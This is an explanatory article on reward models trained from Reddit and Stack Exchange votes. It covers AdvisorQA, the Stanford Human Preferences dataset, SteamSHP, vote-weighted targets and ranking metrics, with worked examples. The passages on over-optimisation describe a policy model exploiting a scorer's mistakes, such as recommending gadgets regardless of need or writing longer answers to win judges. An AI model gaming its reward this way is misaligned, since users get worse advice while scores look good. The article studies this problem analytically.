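# Reward models for helpful advice trained on community votes, and how they are validated

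## How votes on answers become a reward model

A reward model is a language model that scores replies, each with a single number, instead of writing them. Developers train it on comparisons between replies, so that the one people preferred scores higher, and then use the scores to test or train other language models. The technique is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The comparisons usually come from paid raters, but for everyday advice they can also come from forums where people describe a problem, strangers answer, and readers vote on the answers.

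A thread from LifeProTips, a Reddit forum, shows the kind of data these reward models learn from. Someone asked how to train their body to wake to an alarm. They had slept through 20 minutes of ringing, then woke at once when their brother quietly said their name. An answer with 68 votes recommended a very loud alarm clock with a vibrating coil that goes under the mattress, for about $50, and a free phone app that rings during light sleep. An answer with 10 votes suggested drinking plenty of water before bed, so that a full bladder would help get them up. A reply that assumed the asker was a teenager and predicted the problem would pass with age got one vote, and a reply telling them to just get up got none.

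Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) print this thread in *AdvisorQA*, a dataset of 10,350 such questions with their answers, to show why votes can stand in for helpfulness. They find the top answer specific and actionable, the water trick creative, and the other two unhelpful for the problem at hand. That is a fair reading, though they chose the thread. The one-vote reply may well be true, but it doesn't help with tomorrow morning, and the voters seem to have cared about that.

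### Why a developer would want the votes

A request for advice has no single correct answer. Older automatic measures of answer quality count the word sequences that a new answer shares with a reference answer, but two good answers may share almost none. If someone has trouble getting out of bed, one answer might suggest a loud clock and another a glass of water, and either might work. Someone therefore has to compare the answers and say which is better.

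Paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that collecting preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. It also captures the opinions of rather few people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using rankings from 40 contractors that covered about 33,000 prompts. The paper acknowledges that the model was fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. Forty contractors are a small sample for questions about personal life, where sensible people differ.

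A thread in AdvisorQA has on average 8.9 answers and 164.2 votes. The number of voters is probably lower, since one reader can vote on several answers, but it is still far more than a developer could pay to read a single question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these voters don't represent the general population. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had already shown another advantage of public data in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They trained scorers first on Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), Reddit and Wikipedia edits, and then on small sets of more specific comparisons. The public data let the scorers learn more from each of those later comparisons.

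### From a language model to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into a prediction of the next token. To build a reward model, developers attach a small layer that turns the hidden state into one number instead. In the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, they keep only the number at the last token. These models work from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state depends on the whole question and answer.

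The new layer's numbers are meaningless until the model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one people preferred. The four answers in the alarm thread form six pairs, and in each pair the answer with more votes counts as preferred.

The labels don't record the size of the vote gap, so the pair with 68 votes against 0 gets the same label as the pair with 1 against 0, though a one-vote gap may only reflect which reply was posted first. A developer can put the size of the gap back into the training. Meta did something like this for its Llama 2 models by adding a term that required a wider difference in score for stronger preferences. Its team dropped the term for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, the improvements shrank at larger scale. The six pairs also overlap, since they share a question and four texts. Scattering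 such pairs through the training data makes the scorer overfit, so Ouyang and colleagues kept all comparisons from one prompt together.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The link between scores and preferences is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. Reward models take the strength to be the exponential of the score, which allows scores to be negative. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

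P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose a partly trained scorer gives the loud clock a score of 1.5 and the glass of water a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the predicted probability that people prefer the clock is 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73, because their difference is also 1.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss. For each pair of answers, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer voters preferred.

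| Score of preferred answer minus score of the other | Probability given to the actual preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The loss is about four times as large when a scorer puts the clock and the water in the wrong order by one point as when it puts them in the right order by one point. The push on the scores is also larger, at 0.73 against 0.27, because it equals one minus the probability in the middle column. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If voters on similar pairs favor one side 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a difference of about 1, and if they split evenly,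 it is lowest at 0.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training general-purpose reasoning models, still uses this method. It fits a Bradley-Terry scorer on top of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, in a single pass through the data. For threads with more than two answers, AdvisorQA uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole ranked lists.

Putting every answer on one scale assumes that the differences between scores add up. If the clock scores 1 higher than the water, and the water scores 1 higher than "you will grow out of it", then the clock must score 2 higher than "you will grow out of it". The formula then sets the probability that a voter prefers the clock at 0.88, whether or not voters behave that way. Lambert points out that measured preferences may not be transitive. People can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set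 of scores can reproduce that cycle.

The scale also has no fixed zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences whenever they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Adding 50 to the score of every answer about alarm clocks, and nothing to the scores of answers about wedding speeches, would not change the loss. An answer that scores 1.5 on one question is therefore not necessarily better advice than an answer that scores 0.9 on another. Winning a comparison doesn't show that an answer is good either, because one answer in a thread of four bad ones will still rank first. To avoid comparing raw scores across questions, Kim and colleagues rank each machine-written answer among four human answers to the same question.

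Developers usually check a finished scorer by measuring its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. They measure it on threads that they kept out of the training data. Guessing gives 50%. A scorer that ordered the alarm thread correctly, except that it swapped the water trick and the growing-out-of-it reply, would get five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

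### Using the score

The score can serve as an evaluation metric. A developer choosing between two chatbots can have both answer the same thousand questions and compare their scores on each one, without hiring raters.

The main alternative is a model judge, a general language model prompted to pick the best of several responses. A typical prompt, which Lambert reproduces from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, instructs the judge to assess helpfulness, accuracy and depth impartially and to ignore the length and order of the answers. A model judge needs no votes, but it has biases that instructions do not always remove. Lambert notes that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and text that resembles its own output.

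The other use is to improve the policy model, the language model that writes the advice. Best-of-n selection does this without further training. The policy model drafts n answers to a question, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy model to imitate example answers, such as a forum's most popular ones. It usually comes first and does not use the score. Its weakness is that a developer must either discard all but the best answers or train the policy model to copy mediocre ones too. Askell and colleagues compared how well imitation and preference training distinguish good responses from bad. Preference training did much better where quality comes in degrees, as it does with summaries, and hardly better where responses simply passed or failed. The quality of advice on waking up surely also comes in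 degrees.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the reward model during training. The policy model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy model close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this is partly because the reward model is accurate only on a certain range of text, and without the penalty the policy model could start generating text outside that range.

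Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but an answer's score is a multiple of the difference between its log-probability under the model being trained and under a frozen copy of that model. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert, drawing on later comparisons, puts DPO slightly behind PPO but says that developers still use it widely because it is much simpler.

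Kim and colleagues used both DPO and PPO on their forum data. The DPO models learned directly from the vote rankings, while the PPO models learned from the trained scorer, which was also the study's main metric. A high score on that metric is weak evidence that a PPO model is good, because the model was trained to raise that score, so Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4 and human raters.

### Votes, raters and other text

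Evaluating a vote-trained score involves checking whether it predicts votes, whether it agrees with people and model judges who compare the same answers, and whether it works outside the source community (the forum that supplied the questions, answers and votes).

Predicting votes is the easiest to test because the forum's votes serve as labels. But the loss rewards the use of any feature that correlates with votes. Helpfulness presumably does, but a good joke or a confident tone might too, and training does not teach the scorer to distinguish them. High pairwise accuracy on new threads from LifeProTips means that the scorer has learned what LifeProTips readers vote for, under the conditions in which they vote.

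Voters and raters judge answers under different conditions. A voter is reading for pleasure, may never have had the problem being discussed, and can vote on one answer without reading the others. A rater sees two answers side by side and is told to pick the more helpful one. A reward model could therefore match voters closely and raters poorly. The reverse is also possible, because errors on pairs with close counts, such as 1 vote against 0, lower the model's accuracy even though raters probably wouldn't consider them errors. A model judge can hardly settle disagreements between voters and raters, because it is biased toward long answers.

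The most could go wrong when a reward model is used outside the community whose votes trained it. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons between outputs of OpenAI's own models, mostly the supervised models that OpenAI then trained with PPO. Lambert considers this kind of match between the training data and the model in question important for RLHF. A reward model trained on forum votes lacks this match, because forum members wrote every answer in its training data, but it is then used to grade machine-written text. Testing it on new threads from the same forum cannot expose the problem, because people wrote those answers too.

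PPO makes the problem worse because it trains the policy model to produce answers that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and attributes it to the reward being at best a proxy for what people want. Suppose that answers naming a gadget happened to do well on LifeProTips. PPO could then produce a policy model that recommends a gadget for every problem, even when one wouldn't help, while the scorer's accuracy on forum threads stayed as high as before.

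## The Stanford Human Preferences dataset: correcting votes for timing and popularity

The loud-alarm answer in the LifeProTips thread got 68 votes and the water trick got 10, but quality may not be the only reason. The alarm answer may have been posted hours earlier, before most of the thread's readers arrived. Its first few votes may have moved it up the page, where more people saw it, and some may have voted for it because others already had. Vote counts also depend on the size of the thread, since no answer could have reached 68 if only thirty people had opened the thread.

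A reward model receives only the text, so most of this distortion reaches it as noise, in the form of incorrect labels. But if a feature of the text correlates with exposure, the model would learn it as part of helpfulness. Length is an example, because quick answers tend to be short and long answers fill the screen.

### What attracts votes on Stack Exchange

In *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues tried to measure what voters respond to. They used records from 250 Stack Exchange communities from 2009 to September 2014, with about five million posts and 23 million votes. These sites list the answers with the highest scores first and put ties in random order. For each vote, the researchers reconstructed the thread as it stood just before, including every answer's position, score, age and length, its author's reputation, and several other attributes. They fitted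 logistic regressions to predict which answer would get the vote, with a separate model for each number of answers from 2 to 20. They scaled all the attributes from 0 to 1 to make the coefficients comparable.

The two attributes that mattered most were the answer's position on the page and its word share, meaning its fraction of all the words in the thread's answers. The author's reputation, the number of links, the readability of the text and the order in which the answers arrived mattered little.

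The result for word share suggests that voters favored answers that were long compared with the answers around them, which fits the idea that such answers attract more attention. If voters had favored longer answers for the extra information, the coefficient for the number of words would probably have been positive too, but it was slightly negative. Word share and number of words overlap, though, so the regression may not separate their effects cleanly.

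Position is harder to interpret, because it depends on earlier votes. An answer may reach the top and keep collecting votes there because it is good. Burghardt and colleagues concede that observational data can't fully separate quality from habit. Their best evidence comes from the site's option for askers to mark one answer as accepted. Voters favored these answers even before the asker accepted them, so voters and askers agree to some extent. Voters favored them more afterwards, although the mark doesn't change the answer. The researchers point out that later voters may also be a different and lazier group.

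All of these effects grew with the number of answers. Questions in the study had almost three answers on average, and AdvisorQA's threads have about three times as many. AdvisorQA's voters therefore had more reason to take shortcuts, and its lower ranks are indeed noisy.

### A rule based on timing

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) deals with one of these distortions, timing, by discarding some comparisons. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built it from 18 Reddit forums (subreddits), and it contains 385,563 preference pairs. Each pair consists of two comments that reply directly to the same post. SHP includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, and it treats that comment as preferred because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. It leaves out pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, because the extra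 time could explain the lead.

Suppose that someone asks at 9:00 why their bread won't rise, and gets four answers. The times and scores here are invented.

| Answer | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the yeast is alive | 9:05 | 40 |
| Buy a bread machine | 9:30 | 12 |
| Put the dough somewhere warm | 11:00 | 25 |
| Use less salt | 14:00 | 30 |

Four answers form six pairs, and the rule keeps three of them. Those three pairs rank the less-salt answer above the warm-place answer, and both above the bread-machine answer. The rule drops all three pairs that include the yeast answer because it was posted first and scored highest, so that answer contributes nothing to the training data.

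The first answer in a thread can only appear as the less preferred one, except where two comments have the same timestamp. This is a drawback if early answers tend to be good, and they may well be. Burghardt and colleagues cite research finding that early answers on Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, tend to come from users with higher reputations.

The rule may also introduce a bias. Since the preferred comment is always the later one, any feature of the text that is more common in later comments helps predict the label. Long, careful answers take time to write, so they tend to arrive late. A scorer could learn to give longer comments higher scores partly because of the correction for timing.

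The rule also doesn't remove the effect of position. It relies on the older comment having had more exposure, but a newer comment that gets a few lucky votes can move to the top and be seen by more people. On Stack Exchange, position mattered far more than order of arrival, so if Reddit works the same way, the rule corrects for the smaller effect.

Earlier votes also still influence later ones. The Stanford team acknowledges that Reddit displays scores publicly, and cites a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues to show that a high score attracts more upvotes. They warn that models trained on SHP may not generalize to settings where people vote without seeing the score. Burghardt and colleagues, however, found that this social influence was not very significant on Stack Exchange.

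Sources contradict each other on this rule. The introduction to the Stanford dataset's page gives it as above, and the data fit that version, since the field for how many seconds later the preferred comment appeared is never negative. But the list of selection criteria on the same page requires the preferred comment to be "written no later than" the other. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) repeat the reversed wording in *Data Checklist*, although three of them helped to build the dataset. The reversed wording is almost certainly a slip, because it would keep exactly the pairs in which the preferred comment could have scored higher just by being posted earlier.

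### Popularity and the choice of forums

A score of 30 is more remarkable in a quiet subreddit than in a busy one. Pairing only comments on the same post mostly corrects for this difference. Large threads are still a problem because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of comments. The Stanford team collected at most 50 comments per post, which could still yield 1,225 pairs.

The dataset also includes only posts with a score of at least 10 and comments with a score of at least 2. Reddit comments start at 1, so a score of 2 means one more upvote than downvotes. Comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question are excluded. The training, validation and test sets contain different posts, so a scorer can't do well on the test by memorizing a thread.

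The Stanford team looked for subreddits where answers rest on something objective, and avoided those that are entirely about personal experience. Four of the 18, on engineering, cooking, baking and changing people's views, supply just over half of the pairs. Others cover law, medicine, cars and human resources. Advice about getting out of bed depends more on the person than advice about baking, which someone could test in a kitchen. SHP is therefore weak evidence about how votes work on life advice.

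A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023), adds data from Stack Exchange and has more than a million examples.

### The SteamSHP models

The same team trained two models on both SHP and Anthropic's comparisons, in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two machine-written replies. Stanford NLP's SteamSHP-Large has 780 million parameters, and SteamSHP-XL has 3 billion.

Both models read a post with two responses and generate the letter A or B, instead of using the scoring layer of a standard reward model. To score a single response, the user puts it in position A, puts a full stop in position B, and takes the probability that the model generates A. Almost any response beats a full stop, so the scores nearly always lie between 0.8 and 1. They are still usable, because scoring two responses separately and comparing the results lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

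The team trained SteamSHP-Large on 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples. They dropped examples that were too long for the model. From SHP, they also dropped every pair in which the preferred comment had less than twice the other's score, and they kept at most five pairs per post. Stanford NLP reports that training on fewer preferences with a stronger signal worked better than training on everything, which makes sense if many narrow wins are due to chance.

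SteamSHP-Large reaches a pairwise accuracy of 72.0% on the test data, and SteamSHP-XL, which has nearly four times as many parameters, reaches 72.8%. The smaller model's accuracy ranges from 67% on baking to 82% on social science, but SHP has only 188 test pairs for social science, so chance could move that figure by several points.

It is hard to judge whether 72% is good, because some test pairs have scores as close as 3 against 2, and nobody knows how accurate a perfect judge of helpfulness would be on them. The Stanford team recommends plotting accuracy against the ratio of the two comments' scores instead of reporting one number, and says that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one. The test pairs were selected with the same timing rule as the training pairs, so even high accuracy on them wouldn't show whether the rule picks out the more helpful comment.

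Stanford NLP's usage example for SteamSHP-Large is a little discouraging. Someone has received 50 pounds of limes instead of 5 and asks what to do with them. One response recommends juicing and zesting the limes and freezing the results in small quantities. The other reads, in full, "Lime marmalade lol". The model picks the second response. This is one example, and marmalade does use a lot of limes, but most people with 50 pounds of them would probably find the first answer more useful.

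### How much of the label is length

Zhang and colleagues measured how far the length of the comments, without their content, predicts the preference labels in SHP. They used a quantity called usable information, which is the amount by which an input reduces a particular model's uncertainty about the label:

usable information = uncertainty without the input − uncertainty with the input

Information is measured in bits. Before reading anything, a model can only guess which of two comments won, so its uncertainty is one bit, as with a fair coin flip. A model that always predicted the winner with full confidence would extract one bit of information.

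T5-base, a small language model, extracted 0.117 bits from the full text of the SHP pairs and 0.066 bits from the difference in length alone. For comparison, a predictor that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time extracts about 0.12 bits, and one at 65% extracts about 0.07. So a model can get much of its improvement in accuracy over guessing from the length difference alone.

Length accounts for between two fifths and a little over half of what the model learned, depending on which estimate one trusts. The higher estimate, 56%, comes from measuring length alone. The lower one comes from measuring what the text adds once the model knows the lengths, which Zhang and colleagues put at 0.069 bits. The length and text figures sum to 0.135 bits, more than the total of 0.117, because every figure is an estimate from a separately trained model. In another test, they repeated the shorter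 comment until it was as long as the other, and the model could then extract only 0.031 bits. That figure may be too low because repeated text is unusual input.

In Anthropic's helpfulness data, where paid workers compared machine-written replies, length alone gave 0.037 bits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that length has a stronger effect in web data than in crowdsourced data. Rare words gave only 0.006 bits across SHP as a whole.

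Voters may still have been right to prefer longer comments. A reply that explains how to test yeast is longer and more useful than one that says "bad yeast". But the Stack Exchange votes went to answers that were long relative to neighboring answers, and relative length also predicts the SHP labels, so visibility probably explains at least some of the effect.

To test how the length effect changes a policy model, Zhang and colleagues removed the SHP pairs in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, which left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. They trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, with DPO on the full set and on the reduced set. Training on the reduced set shortened the average answer from 108.8 words to 56.6, but lowered the model's accuracy in telling preferred comments from rejected ones by only 0.11%. So about half the words in the original answers came from large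 length differences in the training pairs, which the model hardly needed to predict votes. Accuracy on vote pairs doesn't measure whether readers would find the shorter answers as helpful.

### Using the number of votes

SHP's labels, like other preference labels, don't record the size of the vote gap. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) adds this information to the labels. One of its examples is an SHP thread about cutting the sugar in recipes, where the comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9.

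Their method replaces the label with a probability. If the two comments have v₁ and v₂ votes, the target probability that people prefer the first is

p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

where c is a constant that they set to 1. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts from the assumption that the true share of people who prefer the first comment could be anything from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the average guess. It then treats each vote as one person's choice between the two comments, and p is the average of the updated guess. In practice it amounts to giving each comment c extra votes, which pulls small counts toward 0.5.

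For the alarm clock and the water trick, with 68 votes against 10, the target is 69/80, or 0.86. For 2 votes against 1 it is 3/5, or 0.60. (SHP itself would leave out a pair with scores of 2 and 1, since both comments need at least 2.)

Training then uses both possible outcomes in the loss, weighted by the target:

loss = −p × log P(first preferred) − (1 − p) × log P(second preferred)

The probabilities P come from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the loss is lowest when the difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of (v₁ + c)/(v₂ + c).

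| Votes | Target probability | Score difference with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 68 against 10 | 0.86 | 1.84 |
| 200 against 100 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 against 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 15 against 14 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

With ordinary labels the target is always 1, so the loss keeps falling however large the difference grows. Cho and colleagues show that in DPO, the gap between preferred and rejected responses kept widening during training with ordinary labels but leveled off with their targets.

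The formula's weakness is that it assumes each vote is a choice between the two comments. Reddit readers vote on comments one at a time, and many never see both. If two comments are equally good but four times as many people see the first, it might get 40 votes and the second 10. The formula then gives 41/52, or 0.79, a fairly strong preference that comes only from the difference in exposure. It corrects for small counts but not for the effects of comment position or earlier votes.

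The correction doesn't filter out crowd-pleasers either. Cho and colleagues cite a thread about why the same shower water feels different on the head and the body. A reply mentioning nerves, with a suggestion to search for "human homunculus", scored 21. Another, explaining that wet hair slows the change in temperature, scored 9. They regard the first as engaging but unclear. Their formula still gives a probability of 22/32, or 0.69, that people prefer it. That is an improvement on treating the preference as certain, with a probability of 1, but it still ranks the first reply higher.

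They tested the method on policy models, using GPT-4-Turbo to compare each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model it started from. On questions from SHP, LLaMA 7B trained with ordinary DPO won only 42.1% of the comparisons, so training on the vote labels made it worse. With the vote-based targets it won 51.8%, about even with the SFT model. On a separate set of general instructions, the vote-based targets raised its win rate by more, from 32.7% to 55.4%. The smaller Pythia 2.8B won 52.9% of the SHP comparisons with ordinary DPO and 53.4% with the vote-based targets, a difference well within the margin of error.

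Length complicates this result too. In SHP, the preferred comments with large vote gaps are about 15% longer than those with small gaps. Cho and colleagues found that their method produced longer answers on this dataset, and model judges tend to favor longer answers. On SHP questions, LLaMA 7B with vote-based targets had a length-controlled win rate of 41.4% against the model before any training on votes, compared with 28.0% for ordinary DPO. The method still helps, but both rates are below 50%, so by this measure the judge preferred the earlier model.

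### Judging a model by the votes it learned from

Unlike a model judge such as GPT-4-Turbo, the judge in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) has a special connection to the votes in SHP. The paper studies whether a small language model can replace human annotators. The small model learns from a portion of the human preferences, then labels the remaining pairs and gives each label a confidence score. A larger policy model trains on those labels, giving more weight to the confident ones.

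Afzali and colleagues run one of their tests on four SHP subreddits, which cover academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. They evaluate the policy models there by counting how often SteamSHP-Large scores the trained model's answer higher than the SFT model's, a measure they call gold reward accuracy.

As a judge, SteamSHP-Large is less reliable than the label "gold" suggests. It mispredicts the votes on about a third of the pairs from the baking subreddit, where it does worst, and its accuracy on engineering and philosophy is also below its average. More importantly, it was trained on votes from the same four subreddits that supply the policy models' training data. The judge and the policy models can therefore learn the same quirks, which would raise the score even if the advice had not improved.

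A good result on this test would still show that the policy model had picked up features that SteamSHP associates with votes and could reproduce them in new answers. It could also show that one training method does this better than another, provided that the better method doesn't score higher just by writing longer answers. SteamSHP was also trained on Anthropic's machine-written replies, and gets 73% of those comparisons right, so machine-written text is closer to its training data than to that of a scorer trained only on forum comments. But finding out whether people would prefer the new answers requires asking them, or at least using a judge that was not trained on the same votes. Afzali and colleagues report a check with GPT-4 for their three main datasets, but not for SHP.

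## AdvisorQA: training a helpfulness score on ranked life advice

Kim and colleagues sought out personal questions for AdvisorQA, whereas the Stanford team avoided forums that are entirely about personal experience because they wanted answers with an objective basis. Most of AdvisorQA comes from LifeProTips, where people ask how to work out a girlfriend's ring size, how to keep their hands cool at a keyboard, or what to do about a friend who tells long stories without pausing. The questions average 75 words because people explain their circumstances, compared with under 11 words in the four older question-answering datasets that the paper lists.

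Kim and colleagues released the dataset in 2024 and published it in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. It has 10,350 threads, 9,350 for training and 1,000 for testing. The training threads include 1,350 from UnethicalLifeProTips, a sister forum that allows only unethical tips.

### Taking votes as helpfulness

On many forums, an upvote can mean that a comment was funny or the reader agreed with it. Kim and colleagues argue that on LifeProTips it usually means the tip would help, since the forum's purpose is to share useful tips. They add that the large number of votes cancels out those cast for other reasons.

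The second argument holds for random votes but not for votes biased in the same direction. If forty readers upvote an answer because they enjoy its joke, more readers would give it more votes. The same is true of answers that get votes because they are at the top of the page.

The votes are also spread very unevenly. The top answer in a thread gets 71.4 on average, and the next four get 32.4, 21.7, 16.3 and 12.7. Together these five take about 155 of the average thread's 164 votes. The last three answers average 2.4, 1.8 and 0.5 votes, so two or three readers could reverse their order. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a first-mover advantage, in which early answers get the attention and later ones get few votes whatever their quality. The Stanford dataset's timing rule would have discarded many of these comparisons. AdvisorQA ranks answers by votes alone, and Kim and colleagues deal with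 the noise by training on the top of each list.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model turns a set of scores into a probability for every possible ranking. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which someone picks the best answer in the thread, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on teaching robots from preferences, describes it the same way. Each choice follows the Bradley-Terry rule, so an answer's chance of being picked next is its strength divided by the total strength of the remaining answers, where strength is the exponential of the score.

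If s₁ is the score of the top answer, s₂ the score of the second, and so on down to s_K, then

P(ranking) = ∏ exp(sₖ) / (exp(sₖ) + exp(sₖ₊₁) + … + exp(s_K)), for k = 1 to K

The symbol ∏ means that the K fractions are multiplied together. Training lowers the negative logarithm of this probability.

Suppose a scorer gives the loud alarm clock a 2, the glass of water a 1, and "you will grow out of it" a 0. The strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability that the clock comes first is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665. Once the clock is placed, the probability that the water comes next is 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.731. Only one answer then remains, so its probability is 1. The whole ranking has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.486, and the other five possible orders make up the remaining 0.514. The loss for this ranking is 0.72.

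| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clock, water, grow out of it | 0.665 × 0.731 | 0.486 |
| Water, clock, grow out of it | 0.245 × 0.881 | 0.216 |
| Clock, grow out of it, water | 0.665 × 0.269 | 0.179 |
| Grow out of it, clock, water | 0.090 × 0.731 | 0.066 |
| Water, grow out of it, clock | 0.245 × 0.119 | 0.029 |
| Grow out of it, water, clock | 0.090 × 0.269 | 0.024 |

With two answers there is only one real choice, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

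The two models also give the same probabilities for pairs within longer lists. The clock ranks above the water in three of the rows, and the probabilities of those rows add up to 0.731, the probability Bradley-Terry gives for a difference of 1. The third answer does not affect how often the clock ranks above the water. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) calls this property internal consistency. It lets a developer break a ranking into pairs and treat each pair as a Bradley-Terry comparison.

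On Reddit, hundreds of readers each upvote some of the comments they happen to see, and their total votes determine the ranking. The formula instead treats the ranking as a series of choices, which is not how it came about. Like ordinary preference labels, the formula also ignores the size of the vote gaps.

Reward models had been trained on ranked lists before. Lambert notes that the developers of Starling, an early family of RLHF chat models, used a Plackett-Luce loss, and that the resulting reward model works like any other.

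### Training the scorer

Kim and colleagues built their scorer on Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained five versions, called PL(K), each of which learns from the top K answers in a thread, with K set to 2, 3, 4, 5 or the length of the whole thread. PL(2) compares only the first answer with the second, so it is an ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer. They made three passes through the data, adjusting the model after each batch of 8 examples.

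The Plackett-Luce formula needs the scores of all K answers at once, because the denominator of each fraction includes every answer still in the list. According to the appendix, Kim and colleagues did not have the hardware to fit a thread's ranked answers into a single batch, so they shuffled the comparisons. They don't give the loss they used after shuffling. Presumably they split each ranking into pairs and applied the Bradley-Terry loss, in which case PL(5) is actually a Bradley-Terry scorer trained on the ten pairs among each thread's top five answers.

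Theory suggests that the choice between the full formula and the split into pairs shouldn't matter much if the rankings are complete. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied a simplified reward model in which only the last layer learns. They proved that both methods converge on the true scores as the data grow, but the full formula's estimates vary less for the same amount of data.

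Overfitting is a more practical worry, because after shuffling, the same answer appears in many batches. The InstructGPT team avoided this and also stopped after one pass through the data because, as Ouyang and colleagues report, further passes quickly overfitted the model. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a similar problem with reward models trained on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses. When the training data included both "A beats B" and "B beats C", adding the implied pair "A beats C" led to an accuracy near 90% on the training data and below 60% on the test data.

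*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, offers a compromise for developers with limited hardware. It puts all the answers to a prompt in one batch if they fit and moves any excess to later batches. This loses some comparisons, but no answer appears in more than one batch. Kim and colleagues shuffled their comparisons and trained on them three times, so their scorer probably overfitted somewhat. Since they tested it on separate threads, overfitting would have lowered their results, and a better training setup might produce a better scorer from the same votes.

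Cutting the list at K also departs from the formula, and better hardware wouldn't fix it. In the table of six rankings, the clock finishes first and the water second with probability 0.486, and the reverse happens with probability 0.216. So when these two answers take the top two places, the clock is first only 69% of the time, although it beats the water 73% of the time overall. A scorer trained on such threads would put the clock about 0.8 above the water, when the true difference is 1. The learned gap shrinks further as threads get longer, because an answer that finishes second among many is usually strong or lucky.

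*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) discusses the general problem. Treating all the pairs in an incomplete ranking as independent comparisons can produce errors that more data will not remove. In the clock example, the error shrinks the difference between the scores without reversing it, so it would harm the predicted probabilities more than the order.

### Measuring a ranking with NDCG

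Pairwise accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but a mistake about the best answer matters more than one about the two worst. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives more weight to the top of the list. Each answer has a relevance value, which is higher for better answers. The measure divides each value by a discount that grows with the answer's position in the scorer's ranking, and adds up the results for the first k places:

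DCG@k = rel₁ / log₂(2) + rel₂ / log₂(3) + … + relₖ / log₂(k + 1)

Dividing this sum by the sum for the perfect order gives NDCG@k, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

The four answers in the alarm thread get relevance values of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from most votes to fewest. In the perfect order, the sum is 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 + 0/2.32, or 4.76.

| Scorer's ranking | DCG@4 | NDCG@4 | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
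| Perfect | 4.76 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Bottom two swapped | 4.69 | 0.99 | 83% |
| Top two swapped | 4.39 | 0.92 | 83% |
| Completely reversed | 2.92 | 0.61 | 0% |

Swapping the clock and water answers lowers NDCG about five times as much as swapping the two bad answers, although each swap is a single mistake. This suits AdvisorQA, where the order of the lowest-ranked answers means little. NDCG values need to be read with care, because a scorer that ranks every answer in reverse still gets 0.61, as the last row shows.

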